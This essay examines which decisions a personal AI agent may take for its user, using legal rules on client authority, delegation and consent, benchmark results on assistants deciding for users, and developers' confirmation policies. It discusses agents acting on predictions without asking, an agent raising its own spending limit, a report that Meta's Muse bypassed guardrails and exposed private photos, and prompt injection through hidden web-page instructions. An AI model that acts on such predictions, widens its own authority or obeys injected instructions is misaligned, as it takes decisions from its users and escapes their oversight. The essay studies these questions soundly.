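A lawyer is the closest existing parallel to a skilled personal agent, because he speaks in his client's name, can bind her to agreements and usually understands her case better than she does. The ABA, the main professional body for American lawyers, divides decisions between them in its Model Rule 1.2(a). The Minnesota Legislature's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* follows it closely. The client sets the objectives of the case, and the lawyer must consult her about the means. The rule also reserves particular decisions to her:

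- whether to settle
- in a criminal case, how to plead
- whether to give up a jury trial
- whether to testify

If Maria sues her landlord over her boiler, her lawyer can decide which questions to ask the plumber, but Maria decides whether to accept $2,000 and drop the case. Her lawyer probably has a better idea than she does of what a court would award, but he is less likely to know how much she would hate another year of the dispute. A perfect model of Maria could predict that too, so the lawyer might wonder why he can't consult it instead of her.

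A lawyer can decide for his client to a limited extent, if she has authorised it. The ABA's official comments allow a client to approve specific steps in advance, including which offers her lawyer should accept. She can withdraw that authority at any time. "Take anything over $1,500" is therefore an acceptable instruction. It is a bounded mandate, like the one Maria could give for her medical records.

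States differ on how far this goes. In Connecticut, according to vLex's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, clients ordinarily can't delegate the reserved decisions to their lawyers. But if an insurance company must defend the client and pay any damages, the state's rule treats her as having agreed to a settlement within her policy limits, where her own money is not at stake.

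In *Tax Authority v. Jackson Hewitt* (2006), more than 150 plaintiffs with the same lawyer had agreed that a majority vote could bind them all to a settlement. New Jersey's supreme court held that the state's rules forbid this, because each client must consent after learning the terms. It still enforced this settlement and applied its ruling only to later cases. One danger of majority voting is that other plaintiffs may accept terms a client dislikes. A perfect model of each client would prevent that, but it wouldn't satisfy the rule, because a client whose model voted for her would still not have seen the terms.

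### Robert McCoy's defence

In 2011 Robert McCoy stood trial in Louisiana for murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the best way to save McCoy's life was to admit the killings and ask for mercy. McCoy objected at every opportunity, in private and in court. English still told the jury that his client had committed three murders, but argued that McCoy's mental state had kept him from forming the intent needed for first-degree murder. McCoy then testified that he was innocent. The jury convicted him and returned three death verdicts.

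In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court gave McCoy a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a lawyer manages the trial but the client chooses its objective, which can be to maintain his innocence. English may have been right about how to avoid execution, but McCoy might have cared more about not admitting that he had killed members of his family, or might have preferred a small hope of freedom to the certainty of life in prison. Howe (2018) reports in *Opinion analysis* that the lawyer must follow the client's instructions on this point even when the lawyer's strategy seems perfectly reasonable.

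A defendant who complains of his lawyer's mistake normally has to show a reasonable chance that the trial would otherwise have ended differently. McCoy didn't have to, because the Court classed English's admission as a *structural* error. The violation was complete once the judge let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. The right exists to let defendants make their own choices about how to protect their liberty, not to prevent wrongful convictions, so a defendant can be wronged by losing the decision whatever the result. Ginsburg also reasoned, more practically, that a lawyer's admission of his client's guilt will almost certainly sway a jury, and nobody can measure by how much. Better prediction might make that effect measurable, but the defendant would still have lost the decision.

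Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that English had not conceded guilt of the crime charged, because English maintained throughout that McCoy lacked the intent for first-degree murder. In passages quoted by Courthouse News, Alito called the right newly discovered and predicted that no lawyer at a retrial would present McCoy's conspiracy theory. He also asked how far the right extends when a charge depends partly on an earlier conviction. The majority did not explain whether a lawyer may concede a conviction that the prosecution can easily prove if the client insists, for absurd reasons, on disputing it. The line between objectives and means is therefore unclear, as is the line between choosing Maria's flight and choosing her seat.

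Maher (2018), in *McCoy v. Louisiana*, is concerned about mentally ill defendants. English believed that his client was ill, and a lawyer in his position may feel that his client will die because of a delusion. The disagreement resembles the one about the patient who fears needles. English pursued the choice he thought would serve McCoy, while the Court protected A(*s*), the choice McCoy actually made, because the law treated McCoy as competent to make it.

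A perfect model of McCoy would have predicted that he would refuse to admit anything. A lawyer who followed that prediction would have respected his objectives better than English did, so the decision rules out overriding a client but doesn't settle whether a lawyer may act on a correct prediction without asking. *Florida v. Nixon* (2004) comes closer to that question. Joe Nixon's lawyer told him about the plan to concede guilt, and Nixon mostly didn't respond, neither approving nor objecting. The Court held that the concession did not automatically violate his rights. But Nixon had at least heard the plan and could have rejected it. Scanlon's view of consent requires that kind of opportunity, and Maria doesn't get it from an agent that acts on its prediction without asking her.

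The rules are stricter for a formal guilty plea. Under *Boykin v. Alabama* (1969), the court record must show that the defendant pleaded voluntarily and understood what he was doing. A lawyer who knew that his client would plead guilty still couldn't enter the plea in the client's absence.

### Duties that stay when the work passes

In liability cases, judges call a duty "non-delegable" when someone who leaves it to a contractor remains responsible for the contractor's carelessness. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), an 18-year-old deckhand worked on a tug whose captain was employed by a different company in the same group. He was supposed to untie the ropes and knock on the wheelhouse when it was safe to move. The captain set off too early, and a rope dragged the deckhand into the water and badly injured him. The House of Lords held his employer liable because an employer must make sure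 its workers have a safe system of work, and it remains responsible even if it leaves that system to another company's captain.

Australia's High Court had reached a similar result in *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), where a contractor's crane operator dropped a piece of metal on a railway worker. In Justice Mason's view, such cases all involve a relationship, like that between hospital and patient or school and pupil, in which one side is specially responsible for the safety of the other, who can reasonably expect someone to take care.

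The leading English case began with a school swimming lesson. A ten-year-old girl got into difficulty and suffered a serious brain injury. The council responsible for her school had left the lessons to an independent contractor. The Court of Appeal ruled against her, and one of its judges feared that a ruling in her favour would have a chilling effect on schools' willingness to offer outside activities, according to the UKSC Blog. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) unanimously reversed that ruling. Lord Sumption held that the duty arises when five conditions are met:

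1. The injured person is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship puts her in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect her.
3. She has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses someone else.
4. The defendant has delegated part of that protective duty, together with the control over her that goes with it.
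5. The other party was negligent in doing the very thing the defendant delegated.

Clyde & Co's *Local Authority* (2013) describes the result as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. The council may still hire a swimming teacher, and would often be wise to, but it can't tell an injured child to seek compensation only from the teacher.

This rule depends on error more than any of the others, since a claim arises only after someone has been careless. But a perfect predictive model would not end such claims, because it would reproduce the person's carelessness. For example, a perfect model of a swimming teacher who looks at his phone during lessons would also fail to notice a drowning child.

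### Contracts that need a particular person

Most contracts let the person hired have someone else do the work. If Maria hires a firm to clear her gutters, she can't object to the owner sending his nephew. But delegation isn't allowed when the client has a real interest in who does the work. If Maria hires a portrait painter, he can't send a substitute, even one whom critics rate more highly.

Two English cases show when a customer must accept a substitute. In *Robson v Drummond* (1831), a man hired a carriage for five years from Sharp, a coachmaker, who was to paint it and keep it in repair. Sharp retired after about three years, and his partner offered to continue. The court let the customer refuse because he might have chosen Sharp for his taste and judgement. In *British Waggon Co v Lea* (1880), the customers had hired railway wagons from a company that later passed the repairs to another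 company. The court held that the customers had to accept the change because any competent workman could do such rough work, and they could hardly have cared who did it.

The American rule makes the reason more explicit. Under section 318 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise normally requires a particular person only to the extent that the other side has a substantial interest in having that person perform or control the work. The person who made the promise remains liable even when a substitute is allowed, so the owner is still responsible if the nephew breaks a gutter.

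Suppose a robot with a perfect model of the painter could reproduce every stroke she would have made. Maria has lost nothing if she wants only the picture, but if she wants a picture by that painter, she hasn't received it and can refuse to pay. Maria could also decide to accept the robot's version. The painter can't make that decision for her, because the rule protects Maria's interest.

### Comparing the rules with the philosophical arguments

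The table sets each rule beside the philosophical argument it most resembles.

| Legal rule | Nearest argument | Whom the rule protects | What must stay | Does it rest on fear of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees decide who gets the money | Answerability | Beneficiaries, and the wishes of whoever set up the trust | Considering the decision, apart from temporary delegation | Partly |
| Clients decide on pleas and settlements | Consent | The client | The decision, though she can authorise some settlements in advance | Mostly not |
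| Non-delegable duties of care | Accountability | People in the defendant's care | Liability only | Yes |
| Personal performance of a contract | Authorship | The other party | The performance, unless the other party accepts a substitute | Partly |

The trustee's position only partly supports the argument from answerability. Elena could fairly ask why Maria had dismissed her, but Judith doesn't normally have to tell a disappointed grandchild why he got nothing. The Court of Appeal decided in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964) that trustees needn't disclose their reasons for such decisions, partly because disclosure could cause family quarrels. Under English law, a trustee must think about the beneficiaries, but they have no general right to hear what she thought. A breach of that duty would be close to Elena's remaining complaint, that nobody had thought about her at all.

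The rules for clients support the main point of the argument from consent, that being right about someone's wishes doesn't give a person authority to act on them. They also support the best reply to that argument, because a client can often give that authority in advance. Guilty pleas are the exception, where the state has its own reason to hear from the defendant because it is about to punish him.

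The contract cases are less useful for questions of authorship than they seem, because contract law deals with what people owe one another, and a creditor can usually accept a substitute. For example, a customer can accept another painter's portrait as full performance of the contract. Maria's brother can excuse her from apologising, but he can't make her agent's message her apology by accepting it.

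Accountability is easier to preserve when a decision is delegated than anything else in the table, a view supported by both the law and philosophers. If Maria's agent floods the flat below while trying to save money on plumbing, a rule that made Maria pay for the damage would protect the neighbour without requiring Maria to choose the plumber herself.

Almost nothing in these rules reflects the value of choosing for oneself. No court would set aside a settlement on the ground that negotiating it would have helped Maria grow as a person. Ginsburg's account of what McCoy might have wanted comes closest. Choosing between a small hope of freedom and a safer life in prison may well be a hard choice in Chang's sense, with no correct answer that a better lawyer could find. But the Court protected McCoy's right to decide, and it would have done so however quickly he had decided.

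### Whose protection Maria gives up

Rules for fiduciaries, the people bound to use entrusted power for someone else's benefit, don't transfer directly to Maria. When Judith delegates, she gives up a protection that belongs to the grandchildren, who may not know about it and never agreed to lose it. Maria is more like a client or beneficiary than a lawyer or trustee, because she gives up only her own protection if she delegates her choice of job.

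The law usually lets people waive protections that exist for their benefit. An adult beneficiary who understands what she is agreeing to can approve something that would otherwise be a breach of trust, and she generally can't sue over it afterwards. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries with capacity who together own all the trust property can end the trust and take the property, whatever the person who set it up wanted. By the same logic, a judge who refused to let Judith delegate would have no reason to stop Maria from delegating decisions about her own affairs.

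A critic of delegation can reply that Maria will change over the years, and that at 60 she may have as little say in a choice made now as a grandchild has in Judith's. The comparison is useful for irrevocable decisions, but as a general rule it would also count against choices Maria makes herself. She binds her older self when she chooses a career without any help, and nobody thinks she needs a trustee's permission for that.

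The comparison with trustees becomes exact when Maria decides for other people. If Judith retires and Maria becomes trustee of her father's trust, she will hold the money for the grandchildren. She could no longer defend using an agent by saying that the choice is hers to give away. Even if the agent divided the money exactly as she would have, her nephew could object that his grandfather had asked her to think about it.

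## Which tasks of a personal AI agent the arguments rule out

Maria's nephew could object if an agent divided the trust money, but not if it renewed her phone plan. An agent that respected the arguments would therefore have to work out which tasks they apply to before acting.

### Five questions about a task

Each argument supplies a question that Maria, or the firm that builds her agent, can ask about any task.

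- *Does it use a power that only she can exercise?* Consenting to surgery does, and so does taking an oath. A prediction can't replace her act, although for some powers an act in advance is enough.
- *Does someone else rely on her having decided?* Her brother does when he reads an apology from her. The phone company doesn't care who chose the plan.
- *Must she answer for it to a third party?* Elena could fairly ask why she had lost her work, and somebody ought to have had a reason.
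- *Is there a settled preference?* If not, the prediction may depend on how someone words the question, and the agent may deprive her of the chance to commit herself.
- *Does choosing it matter to her?* It does if the process value of choosing exceeds the cost of her attention.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. If none of them gives Maria a reason to decide for herself, the agent can *act* on the general authority she gave it at setup and tell her afterwards. If one does, the agent can sometimes *act within a prior authorisation*, where she has already named this kind of task and set limits. Otherwise it should *ask her*.

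Maria is free to disregard some of the reasons for asking her. If she finds careers tedious, she may let the agent pick her job, and any loss is her own. But she can't waive her brother's interest in a real apology or Elena's claim to an explanation, because those belong to them. She can consent in advance for many purposes, but not all.

### Maria's six requests

| Request | Verdict | Argument behind it | Main dispute |
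|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the phone plan | Act | No argument against: her preference is settled and choosing is worth less than the time it takes | Mill's followers might want her to read some contracts for practice |
| Share medical records with a research firm | Act within a prior authorisation | Consent: only she can give it, but she can give it early for a stated kind of study | Critics of broad consent think she must know about the particular study |
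| Consent to an operation | Ask her | Consent: it is her body, and she is awake | Perhaps a patient who understands what she is giving up may leave even this to an agent |
| Pick one of two job offers | Ask her | No settled preference, and a high process value | On Raz's view, the agent merely selects one of two eligible jobs |
| Apologise to her brother | Ask her | Authorship: he relies on her having admitted the wrong | Some people think he loses nothing if he never finds out |
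| Settle the terms of her will | Ask her | The law: a will that an agent made for her would ordinarily be void | Fullagar and Hoffmann disagreed about whether the choice must be her own |

Whether the agent may share Maria's medical records depends on what she wrote. Her bounded mandate covered diabetes studies at universities, so the agent has to ask her before sharing them with a commercial research firm, even though it correctly predicts that she would agree. The verdict on the operation changes if she is unconscious and the decision can't wait.

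A legislature could change the conclusion about the will more easily than the others. If Maria has wanted for twenty years to leave the house to her niece, she has no hard choice to make, and she would lose little under a law that let her agent write this into her will. The conclusion about the apology is the hardest to change, because no statute could make the agent's message an admission by Maria.

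Unlike any of the six requests, dismissing Elena and dividing the trust money depend mainly on answerability, and the agent should ask Maria about both.

These verdicts apply only to the decisions themselves. The agent can still compare the two pension schemes, find out how long patients take to recover from the operation, remind Maria that her brother is upset, and draft the will for her to correct. Such work takes up most of the time in these tasks.

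### What asking is for when the answer is known

When the agent asks Maria whether she consents to her operation, it already knows she will say yes. The question still has a purpose, because it lets her consent. Similarly, a wedding officiant asks the bride whether she takes the groom, though everybody in the room knows the answer, because she marries him by saying yes.

The agent's reason for asking determines what its question must achieve. For the operation, Maria must understand what she is permitting and still be able to prevent it by refusing. The agent is certain what she will say, but it must wait for her reply before returning the form, because asking afterwards would only notify her.

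An apology requires her to think about what she did to her brother. Before dismissing Elena, she has to consider the reasons for and against it, so that she can give Elena reasons when she phones. Choosing between the jobs requires the most from her, because she can hardly commit to one without time to imagine doing it.

Whether the agent should show Maria its forecast is less clear. Hieronymi's cases suggest that she can know what she will decide and still decide it. But a forecast at the top of the message may lead her to consider whether it is accurate when she ought to be considering the jobs. The agent would do better to present the offers first and give its prediction only if she asks.

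It matters that Maria chooses the job herself, just as it matters that a couple say their vows even when the guests know what they will say. Someone who favours wide delegation may call this theatre, because Maria will spend twenty hours on the decision and end up with the job the agent could have accepted on Monday. The lost time is a real drawback, but the objection considers only which job she ends up with.

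### One click or an open choice

Maria spends less time approving one option with a click than choosing from all the options with none selected, and for many tasks the click is enough.

One danger is the default effect, the pull of an option that is already selected. Let *s*₀ be the situation in which Maria sees both job offers with neither selected, and *s*_A and *s*_B the situations in which the agent has already selected A or B. The proposal has no effect on the result when

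C(*s*₀) = C(*s*_A) = C(*s*_B).

Today a designer would have to run an experiment to find out whether this holds, and the results would apply only to people on average. With a perfect model, the agent could check whether it holds for Maria before sending anything. The three values would probably be equal for the phone plan but might differ for the jobs, and if they do, the agent should leave the choice open.

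The equation is necessary but not sufficient, because Maria might accept the charity's job in all three situations and think about it properly only when neither offer is selected. A click is enough when she already knows what she is agreeing to, her preference is settled, and only her consent is missing. It is enough for the lease if the landlord's offer arrives while she is awake, and for a research firm's request just outside her mandate if she can see from the message who wants the records and why. A click can even complete an apology, if she remembers telling Aunt Rosa and means the words in the draft. It can't replace a conversation with the surgeon, but it can record her consent to surgery afterward.

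A perfect model would also predict whether Maria would read the message. If it predicts that she will tap "yes" at eleven at night without opening the attachment, asking her then would produce an answer and nothing else of value. The agent could wait until Saturday morning, but if she would choose the firm when tired and the charity when rested, the agent would determine which job she takes by choosing when to ask. Letting Maria set the hours for serious questions avoids most of this problem.

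### The cost of too many requests

Even if asking has value, the agent should not ask about everything, because people who have to approve many requests soon stop reading them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, which is partly why doctors ignored the relevant ones too.

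Meta's executives gave the same concern as a reason to limit their agent's requests for approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that they worried that people would approve requests by reflex, which can make an agent less safe.

Suppose Maria will give her agent twenty minutes of attention a day. That allows four minutes each for five requests, but only thirty seconds each for forty. Asking about the phone plan therefore takes two minutes and also makes her less likely to read the request about her medical records. The rule that asking is worthwhile when *P* > *c* treats each request separately, so *c* has to be corrected to include the process value that the request removes from all the others that day.

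An agent that asks about everything gives Maria less control than one that asks about three things a week. Asking about everything may still suit the firm that built the agent, because the firm would have a record of her approving each step.

### When the model answers for her

Suppose Maria tires of even three questions a week and lets a second program, which uses the same perfect model, answer her messages. The agent asks, "May I accept the charity's offer?" and the second program replies "Yes." The log looks exactly as it would if Maria had replied herself, and the answer is the one she would have given.

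If this counted as asking, the verdict "ask her" would exclude nothing, because an agent could always put its question to a copy of its own model. To see why it doesn't count, let *q*₁ be the agent's question about the job. The program's reply is a prediction of Maria's answer to *q*₁, so the agent needs some permission to treat the prediction as her answer. That raises a new question, *q*₂: "May I treat the predicted answer to *q*₁ as yours?" The model predicts a yes to this as well, but relying on that prediction requires a yes to *q*₃, and so on. In general:

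*q*ₙ₊₁: may the agent treat the predicted answer to *q*ₙ as Maria's answer?

The model can be right at every level, and Maria still hasn't answered anything.

In Maria's case, the agent's permission at each level depends on the level above, so it has no permission at any level until she gives some. A defender of delegation could reply that some endless series are harmless. For example, if snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, true that this is true, and so on without end. But in that series each truth follows from the one before, and the first depends only on snow being white.

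The regress is a problem mainly for the will-based view of consent. On Scanlon's view, a real notice at any level, with time to object, might be enough for ordinary matters. But a second program that answers without Maria's knowledge gives her no chance to object.

In a subtler version, Maria still answers, but the model predicts which decisions she would want to make herself, and only those reach her.

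The wording matters here too, since Maria might not want to deal with "household savings" but very much want to decide whether Elena keeps her work. Asking Maria whether she wants to decide something can also reveal what it is. Doctors face this problem when a genetic test turns up a serious risk that nobody was looking for. If they ask the patient whether she wants to know about unexpected findings, she will guess that they have found something. Similarly, Maria can't say whether she wants to decide about the charity's offer without learning that there is one. If the model predicts what she would say before she knew of the offer, she may never hear of something she would have cared about. If it predicts what she would say afterwards, it relies on her reaction to news that it then withholds.

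### A rule that Maria sets herself

Stopping the regress takes one real answer from Maria, which she can give in advance. She might write, "Ask me about anything medical, anything over $500, and anything that ends an arrangement with a person. Handle the rest as I would." If she wrote this herself and knows roughly which decisions she is keeping and which she is delegating, the agent doesn't need *q*₂ for the phone plan, because she has already permitted the renewal.

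"Ask me whenever I would want you to" is also a real instruction, and it stops the regress. But it gives the agent an open mandate to decide which questions to ask, instead of which answers to give. Maria would know that the agent's choices matched her wishes, but not which questions it had left out, and she would have difficulty finding out later. A rule that names kinds of task is cruder, and the agent will sometimes bother her about a $510 boiler repair, but she can tell what she has agreed to.

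Any rule leaves doubtful cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked in 1958 whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles and roller skates. Maria's agent might have to decide whether an operation on her dog counts as medical. It could predict how she would read her own rule, but it would then be using prediction to interpret a permission she gave instead of inventing one. When she would hesitate herself, the agent should ask. She could also review its actions each month, in line with Kuflik's idea of oversight, and change the rule if she dislikes the results.

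Giving the agent a rule in advance doesn't help with acts that need Maria's own judgement when they happen. If she tells the agent to apologise whenever she would owe an apology, it has her permission to write, but her instruction can't establish whether she was sorry.

The agent must also not change the rule itself. If it predicted that Maria would raise the limit to $1,000 and raised it without asking her, the regress would start again.

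### What people delegate now

The best public evidence about which tasks people give to general agents is a year old. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with an assistant that can send emails, book flights and buy things. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed the assistant's use from 9 July to 22 October that year. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity. They measured adoption across millions of users, then sorted every request that a random 100,000 users made to the agent into 90 kinds of task.

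| Topic | Share of requests to the agent |
|---|---|
| Productivity, such as documents, email and accounts | 36% |
| Learning and research | 21% |
| Media | 16% |
| Shopping | 10% |

About 55% of the requests were for personal use. The ten most common tasks made up 55% of the total, and the top five were help with exercises (9%), summarising research (7%), creating or editing documents (7%), searching for products (6%) and searching for research (6%). The classification also includes making purchases, booking flights, trading shares and completing job applications, but none of these were in the top five. People mostly asked for text or information that they could look over before using it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which examines use of OpenAI's Codex agent, also describes much drafting, data analysis and message coordination outside programming.

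The exercises are hard to classify. Yang and colleagues place them under courses, so they are presumably homework and quizzes. A student who asks for an explanation delegates nothing that matters, but one who has the agent fill in the answers loses the practice, and his teacher relies on him to have done the work himself. The figures don't separate these two kinds of request. If many were of the second kind, both Mill's argument and the question about other people's reliance count against the agent's most common use, even though hardly anyone would call a quiz an important decision.

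These users were also early adopters. An average user from the first day of the launch made nine times as many requests to the agent as an average user who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October. The data record what people asked for but not how much the agent decided, so a request to buy shoes could have meant one particular pair or whichever pair the agent chose.

### A test of whether assistants decide for people

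*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants leave important decisions to the people who consult them. For its "Defer Important Decisions" test, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages, and the researchers' software selected 500 for quality and variety. In each message, someone describes a serious choice, begs the assistant to make it and promises to follow the answer. In one, a woman with early breast cancer has four days to choose between two operations. Assistants consistently handed the decision back in early versions of the test, so the researchers made it harder by adding reasons for the assistant to decide, such as exhaustion or conflicting advice from experts.

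OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 8 for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, 4 for subtler steering, and 2 for each of several omissions, such as not telling the person that the decision was hers.

The 25 assistants, all from August 2025 or earlier, averaged 39.2%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The highest-scoring OpenAI model was o3, which also graded the replies. This could suggest bias, but three other models that graded most of the same replies ranked the assistants in nearly the same order.

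In a later check, Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 different standing instructions, of the kind a firm writes before anyone uses the model. One was to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions, and another was to follow requests directly and efficiently. Scores for deferring decisions to the user averaged 30.1 points higher under the autonomy instruction. The gap was 51.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the difference is simple obedience, since the autonomy instruction described the behaviour that the test measures. Even so, whether an assistant makes a decision for a user seems to depend heavily on an instruction the user never sees.

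The test is based partly on the concern that models make mistakes. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on present-day models for such decisions after a single message, and replies lose points for guessing at facts. But they also appeal to what philosophers call sourcehood, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her own actions. A perfect model that simply stated the woman's choice of operation would still lose the 8 points, even though it made no false guesses about her.

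The scoring counts an assistant as having failed the woman if it agrees to decide for her. That is debatable, because she has asked someone else to decide, as Walker's patient asked his daughter, and a refusal may return her to a decision that she has said she can't face. The test would be fairer to delegation if it distinguished people who have thought about handing over a decision from people who are panicking, though the writers of these messages made nearly everyone in them exhausted.

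### The rules that developers publish

Current agents ask for confirmation according to rules that their makers publish. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent, which works in its own browser on a remote computer, should ask before any step that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other commitment, such as a payment or a booking. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting and doesn't remove these requests. By default, users also approve the wording and recipients before ChatGPT sends a text message through Apple's Messages (OpenAI release note, 2026).

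Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* offers three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, checks its own actions for danger and asks only when necessary, or doesn't pause. In every mode, some steps still need the user's explicit permission and others are forbidden. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* separates steps Gemini should confirm with the user from steps it may hand back for her to complete.

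A second program, Sentinel, checks the actions that Meta's Muse attempts. According to Axios, Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user, who can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A permission limited in this way is a bounded mandate implemented in software. Stripe, which handles the payments, says that users approve the total in the chat for every purchase, and Gear Live (2026) reports that Muse also asks before it sends email.

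| Developer | Refuses or leaves to the user | Asks first | Can do without a further request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Steps a website blocks | Payments, bookings, other commitments | Comparing products on permitted sites |
| Anthropic | Purchases, new accounts, share trades, permanent deletion | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information | In automatic mode, other steps that pass a safety check |
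| Google | Final payment, terms of service, new accounts | Messages, web forms, calendar events, changes to the user's data | Filling a shopping cart under an approved plan |
| Meta | Actions that Sentinel blocks | Purchases, emails, other sensitive actions | Lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised |

The companies' stated reasons nearly all concern errors and attacks. Google warns that Gemini may order the wrong quantity, and that a web page can contain hidden instructions that trick the agent, an attack called prompt injection. 9to5Google says the confirmations guard against both dangers. OpenAI lists prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, and Anthropic designed the safety check in its automatic mode to catch attacks and data leaks. These fears are reasonable, since Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration* cites an internal report that Muse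 bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's private photos, and Robb's keyboard sale went wrong after the launch.

With a perfect model, most requests to confirm a purchase would be unnecessary, because the agent would buy only what Maria would buy, even if a hidden instruction told it to do otherwise. Some developers might still ask for confirmation. Google tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, and a record of approval would still be useful in a dispute.

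The agent should still ask for confirmation before sending some messages. It should not send Maria's apology until she has read it, but it can send a note agreeing to meet the plumber at nine without asking. The published rules treat both as messages, and would treat an email accepting the charity's job the same way. They sort tasks by the type of step, such as a payment or a form, because software can recognise those. The five questions instead consider what is at stake in the decision, which is much harder to detect without a good model of the person.

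Anthropic requires Claude to get explicit permission before it changes its permission settings or grants authorisations, whichever mode the user has chosen, and this rule would be right for a perfect agent too. It is presumably meant to stop an attacker from widening the agent's access, but it also stops an agent from expanding its own authority because it predicts that the user would agree. Other parts of the guide are closer to the filter that decides which questions reach Maria. In the automatic mode, which is the default in one version of the product, a model determines when to interrupt the user. The model screens for danger and doesn't try to predict which decisions she would like to make, and a user who has never opened the menu hasn't set that rule herself.

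All four sets of rules apply only when the agent does something. If Maria's agent predicts that she would turn down the charity's offer and lets it expire, the agent makes no payment, sends no message and submits no form. The published rules would therefore not require it to tell her that the charity had written.
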